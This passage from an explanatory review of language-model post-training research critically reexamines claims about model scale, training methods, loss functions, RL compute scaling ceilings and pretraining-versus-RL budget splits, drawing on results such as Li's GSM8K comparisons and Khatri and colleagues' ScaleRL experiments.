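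The 50 points for scale come from a gap that existed before Li trained anything. The first row shows the largest model already 56 points ahead of the smallest. Size explains only part of that gap, because Li started from Instruct models that Alibaba had already fine-tuned, and tested the smallest without worked examples but the largest with eight.

The ranking also changes if one compares only the two smallest models. They differ by 11.6 points before training, while the methods at 1.5 billion parameters range from 38.7 to 58.0, a spread of 19.3 points, so the method matters more than the size over this range. That spread excludes a failed run with CISPO, MiniMax's alternative to clipping, which scored 5.2%. Including it would widen the spread to 53 points, about as much as Li attributes to scale.

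Li also tested a 3-billion-parameter model, but its scores mostly reflect how it formatted its answers. Before training, it got 10.7% under strict marking, which requires the expected format, and 62.9% under lenient marking, which looks for the right number anywhere suitable in the text. So the drop in strict scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to this one doesn't mean the larger model was worse at maths.

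Format also explains part of Li's most striking result, that SimPO is the worst of the main offline methods on small models but the best at 7 billion parameters. Under lenient marking, DPO leads at 7 billion, SimPO comes next to last, and the spread among the five methods falls from 9.4 points to 4.7. Rankings still change with size, since SFT is the best offline method at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion under either marking.

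The 9 points for online training are the difference between the GRPO variant and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. SFT, which is also offline, trails the GRPO variant by only 3.6 points at that size. At 0.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant was slightly behind DPO, and Li did not run it on the larger models. Online training is also one of the paradigms, so the second and third items in the ranking overlap.

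Li tested the loss function by comparing DPO with 19 modified versions, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each. None was reliably better than DPO, and SimPO was reliably worse. But the averages ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%, with DPO at 49.8%, so it isn't clear why the loss function should account for only about 1 point.

Failing to find a reliable difference is also weak evidence that there is none. With so many comparisons, some would look impressive by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026. DPO's own score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. By a rough calculation, five runs per method would usually detect only differences of about 7 points or more at that threshold. Li's estimate of 1 point is far too optimistic. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO. That might be a real improvement, but the experiment gives developers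 little reason to replace DPO with any particular variant.

The choice of test made more difference than any of this. At 1.5 billion parameters, the 19.3-point spread between methods on GSM8K shrank to 0.5 points on both MATH, a set of harder problems, and tests of general reasoning. On the general tests, no method moved the average more than 0.3 points from where it had started, so the choice of method couldn't change the score much.

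### When a better base model doesn't help

The comparison of PPO with REINFORCE by Ahmadian and colleagues also contains a test of the base model, because they trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogues. These are the win rates, in per cent:

| Method | Pythia | Llama | Gain from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 43.7 | 64.1 | 20.4 |
| DPO | 39.0 | 61.9 | 22.9 |
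| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 37.9 | 55.3 | 17.4 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 36.4 | 52.3 | 15.9 |
| PPO | 29.2 | 32.0 | 2.8 |

The choice of base model hardly affects the win rate under PPO but changes it by 20 points under RLOO. Switching from PPO to RLOO raises the win rate by 14.5 points on Pythia and 32.1 on Llama. Each win rate comes from about 1,000 prompts, so chance alone can't explain such differences.

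The most likely explanation is the failed PPO run on Llama, which produced twelve-word answers. If PPO is excluded, changing the base model changes results by 16 to 23 points, while the other methods in the table differ by at most 12 on either model. Whether the algorithm or the base model appears more important therefore depends on whether that one suspect run is included.

The switch to Llama also changed the reward model, because Ahmadian and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from the same SFT model. Some of the gain may therefore come from better rewards.

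### Choices that raise the ceiling and choices that save time

These studies compare scores at the end of training, so the results also depend on when training stopped. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, treated the amount of training as another variable. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly on maths with an 8-billion-parameter model, and fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems that each run solved:

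score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the computation spent so far and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited computation. M is the computation at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Changes that affect only M or B make training faster or slower, while changes that affect A raise or lower the ceiling.

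Batch size shows why the difference matters. With a batch size of 768, the fitted ceiling was 0.610 and the halfway point about 2,500 GPU-hours. With 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645 and the halfway point about 10,900. If both runs started at 0.30 (an assumed figure), the curves give these scores:

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
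| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A team with 5,000 GPU-hours would reject the larger batch, and a team with 100,000 would choose it.

One of the largest effects came from numerical precision. A mismatch between the generating and training programs distorts probability ratios, and computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers reduces that mismatch. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in Khatri and colleagues' initial recipe, a form of GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with the much larger Llama 4 Scout raised the ceiling of their final recipe only slightly more, from 0.61 to 0.71.

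In the final recipe, ScaleRL, the same correction made no measurable difference to the ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained. The ceilings all stayed within 0.02 of each other, about as much as repeated runs of one recipe vary. Going back from CISPO to DAPO's loss made training less efficient but didn't lower the ceiling either, although CISPO had raised it by a large margin on the initial recipe.

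CISPO and the higher precision may be partial substitutes. If either can prevent most of the damage from faulty ratios, removing only one does little harm. An experiment that removes components one at a time would then make both look unimportant, even if removing both would do much more harm. Khatri and colleagues argue for keeping such components because they can matter in other settings, and the higher precision did help again on Scout.

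CISPO succeeded here but collapsed in Li's experiments. Li kept its ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, whereas Khatri and colleagues set no lower limit and tried upper limits of 4, 5 and 8, which all worked about equally well. The same method can therefore be useless or the best available depending on its settings, so a comparison of named algorithms is partly a comparison of their settings.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) concludes from this work that data, the quality of the automatic checks and the model's architecture can raise the ceiling, while the loss, sampling and precision mainly affect efficiency. That fits the experiments on the final recipe, but in those on the initial one, both the loss and the precision changed the ceiling. Algorithmic details seem to limit the final score when something in the recipe is broken, and mostly affect speed once the recipe works.

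Nobody observes a ceiling directly, though. For their longest run on the 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.645 from the first half of training, but fitting a power law to the same points gave 1.0, a perfect score. Their curve predicted the rest of the run well. The ceiling of 0.52 for the initial recipe is less certain, because that recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most teams' budgets. It found that Khatri and colleagues' curve and a simpler one with no ceiling both fit the available data almost perfectly. The two curves' predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation on maths, and less so on coding and planning.

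These experiments don't test PPO's value model, because Khatri and colleagues calculated advantages by comparing answers to the same prompt. One of their options has "PPO" in its name, but there the term refers to how often the model generates new answers. They also didn't use human preferences, and a fallible reward model might limit the score before it reached any of these ceilings.

### Dividing a fixed budget

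Different factors can be compared by how much each improves results for the same amount of compute. For example, a developer can put a thousand GPU-hours into a longer pretraining run or into more reinforcement learning and see which brings the larger gain. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison within reinforcement learning. It keeps total compute roughly fixed and varies how much goes to a larger model, more or longer sampled answers, more training steps and better feedback.

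In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Doing this with large language models would be extremely expensive, so they used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. The experiment covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

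The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total budget. With a small budget, it was better to spend nearly all of it on pretraining, because reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller gains, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

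Models pretrained on more games started reinforcement learning with higher scores and also gained more from each tenfold increase in computation. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Some of the improvement seen during reinforcement learning is therefore due to pretraining.

The answer again depended on the measure. Reinforcement learning clearly increased the share of puzzles that a model solved at the first attempt. With 16 attempts, the larger models gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, and more pretraining was often the better use of computation. This resembles Yue and colleagues' result for maths, where base models caught up with models trained by reinforcement learning when they had enough attempts. But Shen and colleagues also looked at individual moves,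 and found that on hard puzzles reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to play correct moves that the fine-tuned model had almost never played, though it also reinforced some wrong ones.

A stronger starting model doesn't always gain more from reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues trained policies with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters against a reward model of fixed size, and the larger policies improved less. Larger models start with higher scores, which leaves less room for improvement. The reward model may also be less reliable at distinguishing good answers from better ones once the policy is more capable than it is.
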